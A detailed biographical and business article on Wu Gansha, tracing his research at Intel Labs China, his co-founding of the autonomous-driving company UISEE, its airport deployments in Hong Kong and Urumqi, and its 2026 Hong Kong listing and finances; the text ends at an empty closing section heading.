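# Wu Gansha: from Intel Labs China to the autonomous-driving company UISEE

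## Education and the Intel years, to 2016

Wu Gansha (吴甘沙) is a Chinese computer engineer and the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of UISEE (驭势科技), a Beijing company that builds autonomous-driving systems. He spent almost sixteen years at Intel, rising from junior engineer to head of Intel Labs China. In 2016 he left to start UISEE with four others, and the company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 20 May 2026. Patents and papers from Intel Labs China, UISEE's prospectus and public talks from both periods make it possible to compare what Wu predicted with what he later built.

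Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5. An L2 car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself, but a human must supervise at all times. An L4 system drives alone, though only within defined places and conditions. The grade reflects who has to watch the road and is a poor guide to how hard the driving is. An L2 car may cope with a motorway in the rain, while an L4 baggage tractor may be able to drive only at a single airport. When testing L4 systems, developers usually put a safety driver on board to take over if the system fails. The operator saves no wages while that person is there, so the commercial case for L4 mostly begins once the safety driver is removed. This tends to happen sooner on closed sites, such as factories and restricted airport areas, where access is controlled and routes are known. UISEE notes in its listing prospectus that L4 vehicles inside Chinese factories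 and logistics parks typically need no public-road licence, although industry safety standards still apply.

### Fudan and the first years at Intel

Wu studied computer science and engineering at Fudan University in Shanghai, earning a bachelor's degree in July 1997 and a master's in June 2000. He joined Intel in July 2000. These dates come from the directors' biographies in the UISEE prospectus, which is the best source for them because the company and its directors are legally responsible for its contents.

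His first assignment was human-computer interaction, the study of how people operate machines. According to 田 (2026), in *江湖已变，旧梦未改，吴甘沙的自动驾驶十年*, a profile for the technology news site Leiphone, Wu soon decided that his strengths lay elsewhere and in his second year asked to move to a core technology team. There he built up his own research project with support from colleagues in the United States. He was a project manager after only three years, in 2003 or a little later, depending on whether the three years run from joining Intel or from the transfer. Wu described advancing steadily, nearly every year, and said this had convinced him that results would bring reward.

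That is a founder's recollection from a quarter of a century later, but parts of it can be checked against the patent record. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists one speech-recognition patent, which covers linking a spoken phrase to a destination. It is the only patent on which Wu is the sole inventor, and it quite possibly came out of the first assignment. The American support is also visible in the patents, as Guei-Yuan Lueh, an Intel engineer in San Jose, shares at least 17 of Wu's first 22 US patents.

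### The technical work

A short IT World Canada profile from the Intel years lists Wu as a member of the Programming Systems Lab and the Embedded Software Lab. It gives his research topics as managed runtimes, the internal design of Intel's XScale processors, many-core architecture, data-parallel programming and tools for writing device drivers. Most of these topics concern how to let programmers write simple code without thinking about the chip and still have that code run well on it.

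A managed runtime is software that runs programs in languages such as Java. It automatically reclaims memory that a program has stopped using, so the programmer doesn't have to free it. This process, called garbage collection, uses processor time and memory, both of which were scarce on the handheld devices for which Intel designed XScale.

Wu, Zhou and Lueh (2007) addressed one such overhead in *Method and system for garbage collection wherein resetting the mark/allocation bit*, a patent filed in March 2004. Zhou is Zhou Xin, another Fudan graduate, who joined Intel in 2002 and later co-founded UISEE. The patent builds on a common design, the mark-sweep collector, which starts with the objects the program is using directly, follows every reference from those objects to others, marks whatever it reaches and frees the memory held by the rest. To record the marks, the collector needs a table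 with one "mark bit" for roughly every four bytes of the heap, the pool of memory the program draws on.

Some collectors cannot distinguish the address of an object from an integer that happens to look like one when they find a number in the program's working area. These "conservative" collectors therefore keep a second table, of "allocation bits", which records where each live object starts. If a number matches no recorded object, the collector can ignore it. With one bit for every four bytes, each table takes up about 3 percent of the heap, and updating the second one also takes processing time.

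Wu and the two co-inventors saw that the collector never needs both tables at the same time. It uses the allocation bits to determine which numbers are real addresses, and needs the mark bits only afterwards, when it follows the references. A single table can therefore hold the allocation bits first, then be cleared and filled with marks. At the end, the collector regenerates allocation bits for the objects that survived. The patent also covers a variant that doesn't record allocation bits until a collection starts, and then works them out only for the segments of the heap that a doubtful number points to. Saving 3 percent of memory is a small gain, but much of the work on runtimes for small devices consisted of such gains.

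The many-core work dealt with bigger machines. *Flexible Parallel Programming for Tera-scale Architectures with Ct* (Ghuloum, Sprangle and Fang, 2007), an Intel white paper that names Wu and Zhou among nine key contributors, explains why this work had become urgent. Each new manufacturing process shrinks the parts of a chip by about 30 percent in each direction, so twice as many transistors fit in the same area, but running them at full speed takes about 1.6 times as much power as before. Power had become the limit, so chip makers were turning to more cores (separate processing units on one chip) instead of ever faster single cores. A program written for one core gains nothing from the others until someone divides up the work. Doing that by hand risks data races, errors in which two cores change the same data and the result depends on which changes it first.

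Intel's proposed remedy was Ct, a form of data-parallel programming. The programmer writes one operation on a whole collection of data, such as "multiply all of these by all of those", and the system divides the work among however many cores the chip has. Ghuloum and colleagues insisted that a program should behave identically on one core and on many, which rules out data races. Their difficult example was the sparse matrix, a large table of numbers in which nearly every entry is zero. Storing only the nonzero entries can shrink the table from hundreds of megabytes to about one, but the rows then differ in length, so giving each core the same number of rows no longer divides the work evenly. Graphics processors of the time handled this badly because their cores could exchange partial results only through slow external memory.

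The white paper was also an argument for Intel's own chips over graphics processors, which later took most of the market for highly parallel computing. The research nevertheless continued for some years. The dblp bibliography *Gansha Wu* includes a 2011 paper on Array Building Blocks, a later Intel system of the same kind, with Wu and Ghuloum among its thirteen authors.

Less is recorded about the device-driver tools. A driver is software through which an operating system controls a particular component, such as a camera or a network card. Makers of embedded devices (computers built into other products) may have to write a new driver for each pairing of component and operating system, and tools that generate some of the code reduce this repeated work. In December 2015 Intel obtained a patent on a related problem, in which Wu and three colleagues proposed converting the input from a peripheral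 device into a format that does not depend on the operating system, so that several machines could share it.

By 2011 Wu had moved to big data, the processing of datasets too large for one computer. He led research on "data monetization", or how the owner of data might earn money from it, which became a theme of his talks. He also led research on in-memory analytics, which keeps data in a computer's main memory during analysis because disks are far slower. This research produced *Using Memory in the Right Way to Accelerate Big Data Processing* (Yan, Yin and colleagues, 2015), a paper that shows how much the earlier work on runtimes carried over. Zhou and Wu were the last two of its six authors. The team found that big-data programs wasted much of the processor's time because what they needed was often missing from the cache, a small, fast store next to the processor, and the processor had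 to wait for main memory.

The team reorganised sorting to reduce cache misses, a technique called "slice-and-merge", and rebuilt the data structure that holds the key-value pairs in which such systems store records. Programs in HiBench, a set of realistic test workloads, ran 1.21 times as fast on average. Intel built the work into its own version of Hadoop, the widely used free software for processing data across many machines. This is better evidence of practical use than any patent on Wu's list, since companies never use many of the patents they obtain.

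The IT World Canada profile credits Wu with more than 10 papers, 22 issued US patents and 14 pending ones. Patent Leaderboard matches the count of issued patents, showing exactly 22 grants up to July 2012 and then none until December 2015. Going by their titles, 14 of the 22 concern managed runtimes, seven concern spreading work over several processors, and the remaining one is the speech patent. The profile adds that the 22 include "10+ international patents", which cannot be literally true of US patents and presumably refers to foreign versions of the same inventions. A companion page, Patent Leaderboard's *Gansha Wu*, puts the final count at 28 for Intel and two for UISEE. Five of the Intel patents were granted only after Wu had left, as applications take years.

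The dblp database lists twelve papers by Wu between 2004 and 2015. He is first author on one, a 2005 paper on memory management. Nearly all the work has many names on it, so his own contribution is hard to isolate. The record suggests he was a productive member, and later a leader, of a stable team.

### From Principal Engineer to head of the laboratory

Intel made Wu a Principal Engineer in 2011. This is a senior rank on the company's technical ladder, which lets engineers advance without moving into management. Principal Engineers are expected to set technical direction beyond their own projects. In the same year Wu took on Intel's Technology Strategic Long Range Planning on big data, an exercise to decide which technologies the company should prepare for, years before any product.

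Sources differ on Wu's role in the planning. IT World Canada's profile describes him as co-leader, while the prospectus and the World Robot Conference's speaker biography, *WU Gansha*, state that he "led" it. "Co-led" is the safer reading because the profile dates from the Intel years and makes the smaller claim, and biographies tend to omit co-leaders over time.

Jesse Fang was then managing director of Intel Labs China, according to slides by Intel (2013). Fang knew Wu's work first-hand, having been one of the Ct white paper's three main authors. In 2013 he and Wu, with two colleagues, published a design for a low-cost personal air-quality monitor. Wu became head of the laboratory in 2014, according to *驭势科技规模真不大！ 2025年营收仅3亿多元 董事长吴甘沙选这个赛道对吗？* (齐, 2026).

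The laboratory did research for the rest of Intel to use. Intel's *Jiqiang Song*, a company page on a later head of the laboratory, lists its output as patents, industry standards, technology transfers to Intel's business units, and reference platforms (designs for other manufacturers to build on). The laboratory also gave Intel a way to work with Chinese partners. The 2013 slides describe research with the operator China Mobile on the future of mobile networks, and a joint laboratory, involving the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing government, for the "internet of things" (everyday objects with sensors and network connections).

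The sources give Wu different titles, probably for the same job. IT World Canada calls him "Director", the World Robot Conference "Managing Director", and the Chinese press 院长, the usual word for the head of an institute. The prospectus gives his last position at Intel as "general manager" and his employer as INTEL China Research Centre Ltd., apparently the legal entity behind the laboratory. It doesn't say when he was appointed, so the 2014 date relies on press reports. It does say that he worked for Intel until March 2016 and joined UISEE on 6 February, so the two jobs overlapped by some weeks.

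According to the World Robot Conference biography, Wu concentrated the laboratory on 5G communications, smart computing and robotics while he was its head. 5G mobile networks were then in preparation, and the focus on them followed naturally from the work with China Mobile. "Smart computing" is a very broad term. Two years is a short time to redirect a research laboratory, and no published results can be tied to the choice of these three fields. At least two of the fields outlasted Wu, since Intel still names 5G and robotics among the laboratory's areas under Song.

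The same biography calls Wu "bold in disruptive organizational experiments". It gives no example, and neither the prospectus nor the IT World Canada profile mentions any such experiments, so the phrase is best treated as conference publicity.

齐 presents Wu as a veteran of China's early research in artificial intelligence and autonomous driving. The published record from Intel does not support the description for autonomous driving. None of the 28 Intel patents or twelve papers mentions vehicles in its title. The closest of the laboratory's three research directions was robotics, which shares many problems of sensing and navigation with self-driving cars. Wu's two patents on autonomous driving both belong to UISEE and date from 2022 and 2023.

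## Leaving Intel and founding UISEE, 2016 to 2018

### Why Wu left

The earliest explanation for Wu's departure comes from a New York Times profile of April 2016, which several other sites copied, including Innovation Toronto in *China's Companies Poised to Take Leap in Developing a Driverless Car*. The profile traces his decision to two events in 2015. Wu first heard the technology writer Michael Malone tell Intel employees that they would fail if they were too cautious. He then attended a leadership course for Intel executives, where the trainer said that a leader designs a future that is unpredictable and "which nobody bets on". Wu lay awake thinking about his well-ordered career and decided to give it up.

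Both events were about risk and neither involved cars, so the story explains why Wu left Intel better than why he chose autonomous driving. He also told it around the time UISEE signed its first financing agreement, on 29 April 2016, and a founder who is raising money has good reason to seem willing to take big risks.

The industrial motive is prominent in accounts from ten years later. In the 2026 profile by 田, Wu describes the founding as joining a once-in-a-century change in transport and logistics, when newcomers could still shape the industry's future. 田 adds a psychological explanation, that Wu expected a start-up to reward results as Intel had. This may be right, but 田 offered it when the outcome was already known.

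Wu had already set out his industrial motive when UISEE started, in an essay that circulated widely. In the passage that 田 quotes, he told the traditional car industry that its opponent this time was "an entirely new era" rather than a single challenger. Even if a company had led for several generations, a latecomer could overturn that lead at the next step. He argued that carmakers were watching for the wrong threat, because knowing how to beat a rival that made better cars would not help them if the skills that mattered were changing. 田 calls the essay a letter of challenge to the old world, and it was addressed to the companies Wu would soon be trying to sell to.

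### The five founders

UISEE was legally established on 3 February 2016. Caproasia's *China Autonomous Driving Solution Company UISEE Technologies (Beijing) Hong Kong IPO* (2026) names the founders as Wu Gansha, Jiang Yan, Peng Jinzhan, Zhao Yong and Zhou Xin.

Wu, Zhou and Peng came from Intel. Zhou, Wu's co-inventor on the garbage-collection patent, had directed the Big Data Lab at Intel Labs China. Peng had directed its Robotics System Laboratory and was the lead system architect of Edison, a tiny computer for connected devices that won four awards at the 2014 CES electronics show. These details come from UISEE's listing prospectus, *Global Offering*, which also credits Zhou with over 23 years in "the autonomous driving industry". That figure must include every year since he joined Intel in 2002, even those he spent on memory management and big data. Peng's last job at Intel was the closest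 of the three to autonomous driving.

The other two founders supplied much of what the Intel group lacked. Zhao specialized in computer vision, the extraction of information from images. According to EqualOcean's *UISEE*, he had worked in the laboratories of Nvidia, HP and Google, was best known as a core member of the team behind Google Glass, and founded the computer-vision company DeepGlint in 2013. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, praised the team in the part of the New York Times profile that Kekenet reproduced. He called the group "an unusual collection of supertalent" and mentioned a "mechanical expert from a university", who was probably Jiang. Lee named only Wu, but the rest of his description fits the other four. He may not have been neutral, since a manager from Innovation Works, the venture firm he founded, now sits on UISEE's board.

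齐 notes that three of the five were also Fudan graduates. Two were Wu and Zhou, and the third was either Jiang or Zhao, since Peng studied elsewhere.

In UISEE's first division of shares, Wu held 54.5 percent, Jiang 10, Zhou and Peng 5 each, Zhao 3, and DeepGlint the remaining 22.5. Zhao also indirectly owned 35.2 percent of DeepGlint, which brought his total economic interest in UISEE to about 11 percent, slightly more than Jiang's. In April 2016 Wu transferred 20 percentage points of his stake, free of charge, to a partnership that UISEE uses to reward staff with shares.

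UISEE's first outside investors put in US$11.25 million in a round that closed in June 2016, valuing the company at about US$64 million before the investment. UISEE was then four months old and still preparing its first technology demonstration, planned for CES in January 2017.

### The name and the first business plan

The name UISEE is an acronym. According to a company description published by IT World Canada, U stands for utilization of time, meaning that people could work during the hours they now spend driving. I stands for "indiscrimination", meaning that children, the elderly and disabled people could all travel by car. S stands for safety, with 90 percent fewer accidents and a million lives saved a year. *UISEE Finds a Shortcut for Driverless Cars* (Liu, 2017), an interview with Wu for a business school's magazine, gives the last two as efficiency and environment. The company description's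 figure for time spent driving, tens of billions of hours a day, seems too high, since it would mean more than an hour for each person on earth.

These aims concern transport as a whole, and the first business plan was just as broad. 田 reports that UISEE's staff reread the 2016 plan before the dinner celebrating the 2026 listing and found that it already contained the terms "AI driver" and "driverless driving in all settings", both of which the company still uses. Wu thought the driver could be separated from the vehicle. Someone who has learned to drive a van doesn't have to learn to see again before driving a taxi. He thought that once the technology matured, every type of vehicle in every setting would run the same driving system, and users would pay a subscription for it.

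The economic argument is that all automated vehicles have to work out where they are, recognise obstacles, choose a path and control the wheels, so a company can write this software once and spread the cost over many products. Each new vehicle then adds only the cost of adapting the software. The vehicles can also pool their data, so that an unusual situation met by one improves the system for all. Wu still argues along these lines. In *国仁对话驭势科技吴甘沙* (国仁, 2026), an interview for the car-technology outlet 车东西, he said UISEE works on passenger cars because they bring data, suppliers and early knowledge of new techniques, which help make its commercial vehicles cheaper.

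How well this works depends on how much of the system is common to all settings. UISEE has to redo much of the remaining work for each one. Safety approval, for example, differs by setting. According to the UISEE prospectus, airport vehicles must meet aviation standards, driverless port trucks usually go through closed testing, joint acceptance and approval for trial operation, and buses need demonstration licences from local pilot programmes. Airport operators and city bus companies also buy in different ways, and selling to one doesn't make it easier to sell to the other. In the early years, as 田 points out, each setting required a great deal of money, and nobody in the industry had yet proved a business model in any of them.

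Data pooling has a similar limit, as Wu's later remarks show. He told 国仁 that data from the restricted areas of airports cannot be gathered on public roads, and that this protects UISEE from competitors. If so, public-road data is a poor substitute for airport data at UISEE too. Some skills, such as recognising a pedestrian, probably transfer, while others, such as understanding the cones that protect an aircraft's engines, probably don't. In 2016 nobody could say how much of the work would depend on each kind of skill.

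### The case for closed sites

By June 2017 Wu was arguing for starting with low-speed vehicles on closed or semi-open sites, and he gave Liu three reasons.

His first reason was that AI at the time performed well on whatever its developers had taught it but could not reason by analogy or generalize from one example. Something new can turn up at any moment on an open road, but on a site that hardly changes, Wu said, "we will be able to test all possible conditions." Weather and people vary on any site, so that was too strong, though testing can cover a larger share of conditions where there are fewer kinds of surprise.

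He also argued that accidents do less damage on closed sites. A slow vehicle in a known place can stop after a collision, whereas on an open road it might drive on and do more. Low speed helps because a vehicle's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 20 kilometres an hour, it has one-ninth of the energy it has at 60.

The third reason was infrastructure. Wu thought driverless cars needed special road signs, charging stations and good wireless coverage, and even Beijing still had places with weak 4G signals. This argument depended most on conditions at the time, because networks improve and vehicles with better on-board software need less outside help.

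A company could therefore wait, as Google was doing, or accept these restrictions and sell something soon. Wu made the case for closed sites in this interview before UISEE began concentrating on Hong Kong's airport in 2019, so he did not invent it later to justify that decision.

Wu's plans in 2017 were still quite different from UISEE's later business. The prototypes were passenger shuttles and sightseeing buses, which UISEE had tested at Guangzhou's Baiyun airport and meant to try in shopping complexes and industrial parks. Another model would link metro stations with housing estates, or serve small towns and villages, where Wu hoped to join the planning early enough for the roads to suit the vehicles. He had not decided how UISEE would make money. It might sell cars, rent them out with operation and maintenance included, or build its system into the plans for new towns. He didn't mention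 the software subscription that was part of the 2016 vision, so it was evidently not yet a working business model.

### Too many products

According to 田, UISEE also started businesses beyond slow shuttles, including robotaxis, driverless minibuses, delivery vehicles and the development of whole vehicles, and later cut them back. The prospectus gives two milestones for the period. In 2017 MC2, a self-driving car designed in-house, won a Red Dot award for design concepts. In 2018 UISEE and a vehicle manufacturer presented a prototype in Liuzhou for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself. Wu had told Liu that mass production might begin in 2018, but the prospectus does not list it as a milestone.

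Money was one constraint on UISEE. A second funding round, agreed in November 2017, brought in US$36 million, for a total of about 324 million yuan at the prospectus's exchange rates. In 2026 Wu told 国仁 that small companies could not afford the airport market because it took more than a billion yuan of research and development. By that measure, UISEE was working on several markets with less than a third of the money needed for one.

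Wu has kept the idea of a single AI driver but now gives an order for where it would be used. In the same interview, he named airports, factories and industrial parks for the near term. Buses, ports, city deliveries and street cleaning would follow in three to five years, and robotaxis and long-distance freight would come last.

### The carmakers' refusals

Carmakers were the obvious customers for a company that did not want to wait for driverless shuttles, and they could also supply data. Liu asked Wu how a start-up could compete with Baidu, the search company that then led the field in China. Wu named three sources of data: UISEE's own test cars, simulators, and partners such as car factories and rental companies with large fleets. He thought simulation was the most promising and compared it to AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. The comparison overstates what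 simulators can do, because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly but can only approximate traffic. Data from real cars therefore still mattered, and most of those cars belonged to other companies.

In UISEE's early years, Wu and his team often visited carmakers. According to 田, they explained that UISEE could develop all the technology itself and that the customer only had to buy the finished system. The carmakers were doing well at the time and had barely heard of UISEE. They thought it meant to replace them, and many of the proposed partnerships went badly.

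The offer understandably alarmed carmakers. Wu believed that driving software would become the valuable part of a car. If he was right, a carmaker that bought all of it from outside would be left with the less valuable part. UISEE was also trying to develop its own vehicles, and Wu had said publicly that newcomers would overthrow the industry.

However, this explanation for the carmakers' refusals comes from UISEE's side, and no carmaker gives its own. Carmakers also had more ordinary reasons to refuse. UISEE had only prototypes in mid-2017, and a manufacturer that puts a supplier's system into its cars takes on safety and reputational risks that a young company can hardly cover. Not every manufacturer turned UISEE away, as the Liuzhou project shows.

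According to 田, Wu first understood at this time that more advanced technology alone does not win customers. At Intel Labs China, his customers had mostly been other parts of Intel, which had no reason to fear that the laboratory would replace them. Making and operating vehicles promised UISEE more revenue than software, but the company eventually gave up both because they made customers wary. Wu now believes that an autonomous-driving company can survive only if its partners want to keep working with it.

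## Airports, the 2020 crisis and the stock market listing, 2019 to 2026

### The Hong Kong airport project

While carmakers were turning UISEE away, Hong Kong International Airport was already testing the company's vehicles, in trials that began in March 2017. Two years later, according to 田, the airport told UISEE that the vehicles would have to work without safety drivers, because only that would bring its costs down.

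The airport project was slow and technically difficult. UISEE could not meet the airport's condition and keep all its other businesses going, so it dropped some of them and concentrated on Hong Kong.

In the first demonstration, held at three or four in the morning when the airport had the least traffic, one vehicle completed a run without trailers while the airport's managers accompanied it throughout. A baggage tractor normally pulls a train of loaded trailers, which lengthen its stopping distance and swing inside its path on bends, so the test left out much of the difficulty. 田 accepts that the test did not prove UISEE could run driverless vehicles at scale, but it persuaded the airport to allow more time.

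UISEE then started a programme called 地牢行动, or "Operation Dungeon". In each round, about 40 developers and testers worked in three shifts around the clock, testing by day and correcting the software at night. Even a small fault, such as a recognition error on one stretch of road in a particular light, could take several attempts to find and fix. Over the years at the airport, UISEE used more than a hundred versions of its driving system and fixed thousands of bugs. It began earning revenue from certified vehicles there in July 2020, more than three years after the first trials.

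Wu describes an airport as a small but complete city. Thousands of vehicles and aircraft move around it every day, including fuel trucks and lifting platforms that a system trained on city streets would not recognize. Work continues at night and in bad weather, and a late tractor can hold up a flight. But an airport is a closed site, so developers can return to the same stretch of road the next night and test it again. Airports also have a reason to buy driverless vehicles. UISEE says in its prospectus that staff are hard to recruit because temperatures on the tarmac can range from -30°C to 50°C and engine noise damages workers' hearing.

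Working to Hong Kong's standards involved many English-language procedures, which Tian says the team found extremely painful. Wu says this helped later because customers in Singapore and the Middle East asked for much the same things.

### The 2020 crisis

UISEE first earned revenue from certified vehicles during its worst year. Investors had become cautious about autonomous driving, and the Covid-19 pandemic had sharply reduced air travel worldwide. In 田's profile, Wu recalled that prospective orders fell through and UISEE had to cut spending to conserve cash. In the 2026 interview with 国仁, he said that customer activity, the market and funding had all nearly stopped, and that he realised for the first time that the company might fail.

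The accounts in the prospectus begin in 2023, so the main evidence for how severe the crisis was is Wu's memory. Other parts of the prospectus suggest that funding resumed before the end of 2020. Three Series B-1 investors signed agreements with Wu in September, November and December 2020, giving him their votes until the company listed. His four co-founders had already agreed in December 2019 to vote with him, so he had more control over UISEE after the crisis than he had a year earlier.

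According to 田, the crisis also led UISEE to give up building vehicles and operating fleets, and to charge for the "AI driver" alone. UISEE did give up the ambition to become a carmaker or a transport operator, but it still sells complete vehicles, which brought in 59.5 percent of its revenue in 2025. It designs tractors, buses and trucks, pays other manufacturers to build them, and installs its driving system at a centre in Jiaxing. It also leases a few vehicles to customers who want to try them before buying.

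Some later evidence suggests that leaving fleets to customers makes financial sense. EACON (易控智驾), which automates mining trucks, has been moving from supplying its own fleets to equipping trucks that its customers provide. 段 (2026) reported in *易控智驾发布2026年中期业绩* that EACON's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, rose from 1.7 percent in the first half of 2025 to 18.9 percent a year later. The change also had a drawback, as revenue fell by 17.3 percent over the same period.

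### Urumqi

UISEE began large-scale driverless operation at Urumqi Tianshan International Airport, in China's far north-west, in April 2025. Wu told 国仁 that by August 2026 the vehicles had driven 1.6 million kilometres there without safety drivers, a pace he called the fastest in the world.

Urumqi posed difficulties that Hong Kong did not. Temperatures fall to -40°C, so UISEE fitted batteries that heat themselves, and blowing snow interferes with the sensors. The vehicles also work on the apron, the area where aircraft park and load, and share the right of way with the aircraft. Wu called this a world first. UISEE also connected its system to the airport's business systems, and Wu said software now dispatches more than 90 percent of cargo and 70 percent of baggage automatically. Dispatching means deciding which vehicle collects which load, so driverless vehicles do not necessarily carry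 all of it.

The distance is roughly 3,300 kilometres a day. UISEE's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports driverless operation with over 100 vehicles for one airport customer in mainland China, probably Urumqi. With 100 vehicles, each would average about 33 kilometres a day, which is believable for short, low-speed trips. This is strong evidence of regular commercial use. One would also need the number of collisions to judge safety, and the frequency of interventions by remote staff to judge the labour saved.

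### The listing and the losses

UISEE listed in Hong Kong on 20 May 2026 under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, which admits technology companies that cannot meet the usual financial tests. It sold 14,461,200 shares at HK$60.30 each. According to the allotment results from UISEE (2026), this raised HK$872.0 million, or HK$795.4 million after expenses. (The interim announcement gives the number of shares issued at this price as 126,725,450, but that is the total number of H shares, the class traded in Hong Kong, and includes those that earlier investors already held.)

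Investors applied for 6,777 times the shares first set aside for the Hong Kong public, which made up only 5 percent of the offering and were worth about HK$44 million. International investors, who had the other 95 percent, applied for 5.66 times the number of shares they eventually received. The shares opened at HK$56, about 7 percent below the offer price (Yu, 2026, *UISEE makes Hong Kong debut, powered by autonomous driving demand*). At the offer price, UISEE was worth HK$9.8 billion, around 26 times its 2025 revenue.

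UISEE had good reason to raise money. It held 113 million yuan in cash at the end of 2025, after its operations used 174 million during the year. Customers took an average of 311 days to pay. UISEE estimated that its cash, short-term investments and unused bank facilities would last about 19 months at the 2025 rate of spending, or 63 months with all the listing proceeds.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
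|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 161.4 | 265.5 | 328.3 | 162.7 |
| Gross margin | 48.8% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| Research and development | 184.4 | 196.4 | 233.7 | 117.2 |
| Loss | 213.1 | 211.6 | 230.2 | 126.4 |

Revenue doubled in two years while the loss hardly changed. The 2025 accounts show why. For every 100 yuan of revenue, UISEE spent 48.9 yuan on the direct cost of what it sold, leaving a gross profit of 51.1 yuan. It also spent 71.2 yuan on research and development, 25.4 on selling and 20.2 on administration, a total of 116.8 yuan, which left it 65.7 yuan short. Smaller items, mainly write-downs on money that customers owed, brought the loss to 70.1 yuan.

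At its 2025 gross margin, UISEE would have needed revenue of about 750 million yuan, 2.3 times what it had, to cover that year's spending on these three kinds of expense. Those expenses rose from 171 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 208 million in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew faster, by 64.9 percent, so the loss fell from 111 yuan per 100 yuan of revenue to 78. UISEE is moving towards breaking even, but its total loss still grew by 14.9 percent.

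Wu told 国仁 that UISEE's gross margin is high for an autonomous-driving company, mainly because of overseas markets. The comparison is partly right. WeRide, which runs robotaxis and minibuses, had a margin of 36.6 percent, according to its *截至2026年6月30日止六个月的中期业绩公告* (2026), and EACON's was lower. But Momenta, which mostly sells driver-assistance systems to carmakers, reached 75 percent excluding share-based pay, according to 刘's *上半年营收16亿元，亏损收窄97%！Momenta今年年底前将部署数百台Robotaxi* (2026).

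UISEE's own accounts show that overseas sales are too small to explain the company's margin, though they may well be more profitable than mainland sales. Hong Kong and foreign countries provided only 7.3 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if those sales had cost UISEE nothing, its margin on the mainland would still have been 49 percent. Mainland revenue also grew faster, by 67 percent against 46 percent elsewhere.

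### How large the lead is

UISEE states in its prospectus that it had 90.5 percent of Greater China's market for L4 commercial vehicles at airports in 2025, by revenue, and 31.7 percent of the market in factories. Both figures come from a report that UISEE commissioned from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan for 800,000 yuan. Across all closed sites, including mines and ports, its share was 3.1 percent.

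Mining largely explains the gap. EACON's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 663 million yuan, twice UISEE's revenue for the whole year. By June 2026 EACON had more than 3,100 driverless trucks in operation, over half of the roughly 6,000 in China.

The market for driverless airport vehicles is still tiny. Airports accounted for 38.9 percent of UISEE's revenue from selling and leasing vehicles in 2025, or about 76 million yuan. If that was 90.5 percent of all driverless airport vehicle sales, the whole market was worth only about 84 million yuan. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because UISEE can't divide by type of site its revenue from software and from driving kits (the sensors, computers and software it sells for other companies' vehicles). The market's small size fits Wu's estimate that only one or two in every 100 airport vehicles are driverless.

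Wu takes the low proportion as a sign that there is much room to grow. It could also mean that airports are slow to buy. By the same calculation, UISEE's airport revenue was about 71 million yuan in 2023, 88 million in 2024 and 76 million in 2025, the year the Urumqi operation began. Most of UISEE's growth in 2025 came from software projects and from vehicles for other kinds of site. The fall in airport revenue may only reflect the timing of a few large orders, and UISEE expected a strong second half of 2026 at airports in Hong Kong and on the mainland.

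By the time of the prospectus, UISEE had begun "collaboration" with 17 airports in China and three overseas. Collaboration can mean much less than regular driverless service. Singapore's Changi Airport, for instance, had been a customer for some time before formal driverless operation began there in the first half of 2026.

Wu told 国仁 that UISEE is the only company in the world running driverless vehicles at scale in airports. Frost & Sullivan reached a similar conclusion in the report that UISEE paid for. Aurrigo in Britain and TractEasy in France also build autonomous baggage tractors and have tested them at working airports, so the claim depends on what counts as scale. It is plausible if the threshold is 100 driverless vehicles at a single airport, but confirming it would require the competitors' fleet figures.

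Wu also said that all competitors are where UISEE was in 2019, which puts UISEE six years ahead. This is a weaker claim, because it assumes that they will need as long as UISEE did. They can start with much better AI models than UISEE had in 2019, and they know airports will accept the result. Wu's answer is that they still lack airport data, that large companies ignore the market, and that medium-sized ones won't spend heavily for a return five years away.

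Yu calls UISEE the first listed company to focus on L4 driving. This claim is hard to defend, since WeRide was already trading in Hong Kong and had about 3,400 L4 vehicles by the end of July 2026. WeRide also sells driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, but so does UISEE, which delivered about 7,800 kits to a passenger-car manufacturer in 2025 as part of an order for 30,000.

That order shows how different the two businesses are. In 2024, UISEE sold 168 kits, to makers of commercial vehicles, at an average of about 290,000 yuan each. In 2025, it sold 7,829 at an average of about 1,300 yuan, but its revenue from kits fell by more than three-quarters. UISEE says it offered a low price because the customer was new and had ordered in bulk.

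### The AI driver subscription

UISEE's 2016 business plan included a subscription, which the company was still trying to establish ten years later. The customer owns the vehicles and pays a recurring fee for the driving system, its upgrades and its upkeep. In September 2026 Wu compared this to hiring a human driver when needed. Customers would avoid paying for the whole system upfront, and UISEE would get more predictable income. According to 东方财富网's *驭势科技加速AI司机商业化兑现与全球化布局* (2026), Wu said that UISEE had formally launched the service that year as it moved from selling driving kits to selling subscriptions.

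田 describes UISEE as turning to subscriptions after the 2020 crisis, but in its May 2026 prospectus UISEE still expected its operation and maintenance services to "gradually evolve" into standard subscription packages. Those services brought in 1.1 million yuan in 2023, 3.3 million in 2024 and 7.4 million in 2025, which was 2.3 percent of that year's revenue. In its August interim results, UISEE listed subscriptions among the business models it would "explore" and did not report their revenue separately. Most likely, subscriptions were an aim from 2016, became the preferred strategy after 2020, and went on sale as a named product only in 2026.

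Wu's description of the change is also misleading about the starting point. Kits provided only 3.2 percent of revenue in 2025 and 15.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Most of the rest came from complete vehicles and custom software, and subscriptions would have to replace those sales before UISEE became a different kind of business.

UISEE said in its prospectus that it expected no material change over the next three years in its cost structure or in the mix of industries and settings that its revenue comes from. This does not directly contradict Wu's announcement, because customers in the same industries could start paying in a different way. But a large shift to subscriptions would probably change the cost structure too. If customers no longer paid for the sensors and computers before a vehicle started work, UISEE would have to pay for them and recover the money over several years, which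 is difficult for a company that already waits ten months for payment. UISEE may mention financial leasing alongside subscriptions because a finance company could then cover the initial cost.

The model also depends on keeping customers. In 2025 UISEE kept two-thirds of its key customers from the year before, and those it kept spent 32 percent less. It explained that one customer was redesigning its vehicle and that two others needed no new software. Such reasons are common in a business that sells projects, and subscriptions are meant to reduce the resulting swings in spending. UISEE expects subscriptions to raise its gross margin once enough customers renew for the service alone, but its accounts do not yet show whether they will.

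### Wu's position at UISEE

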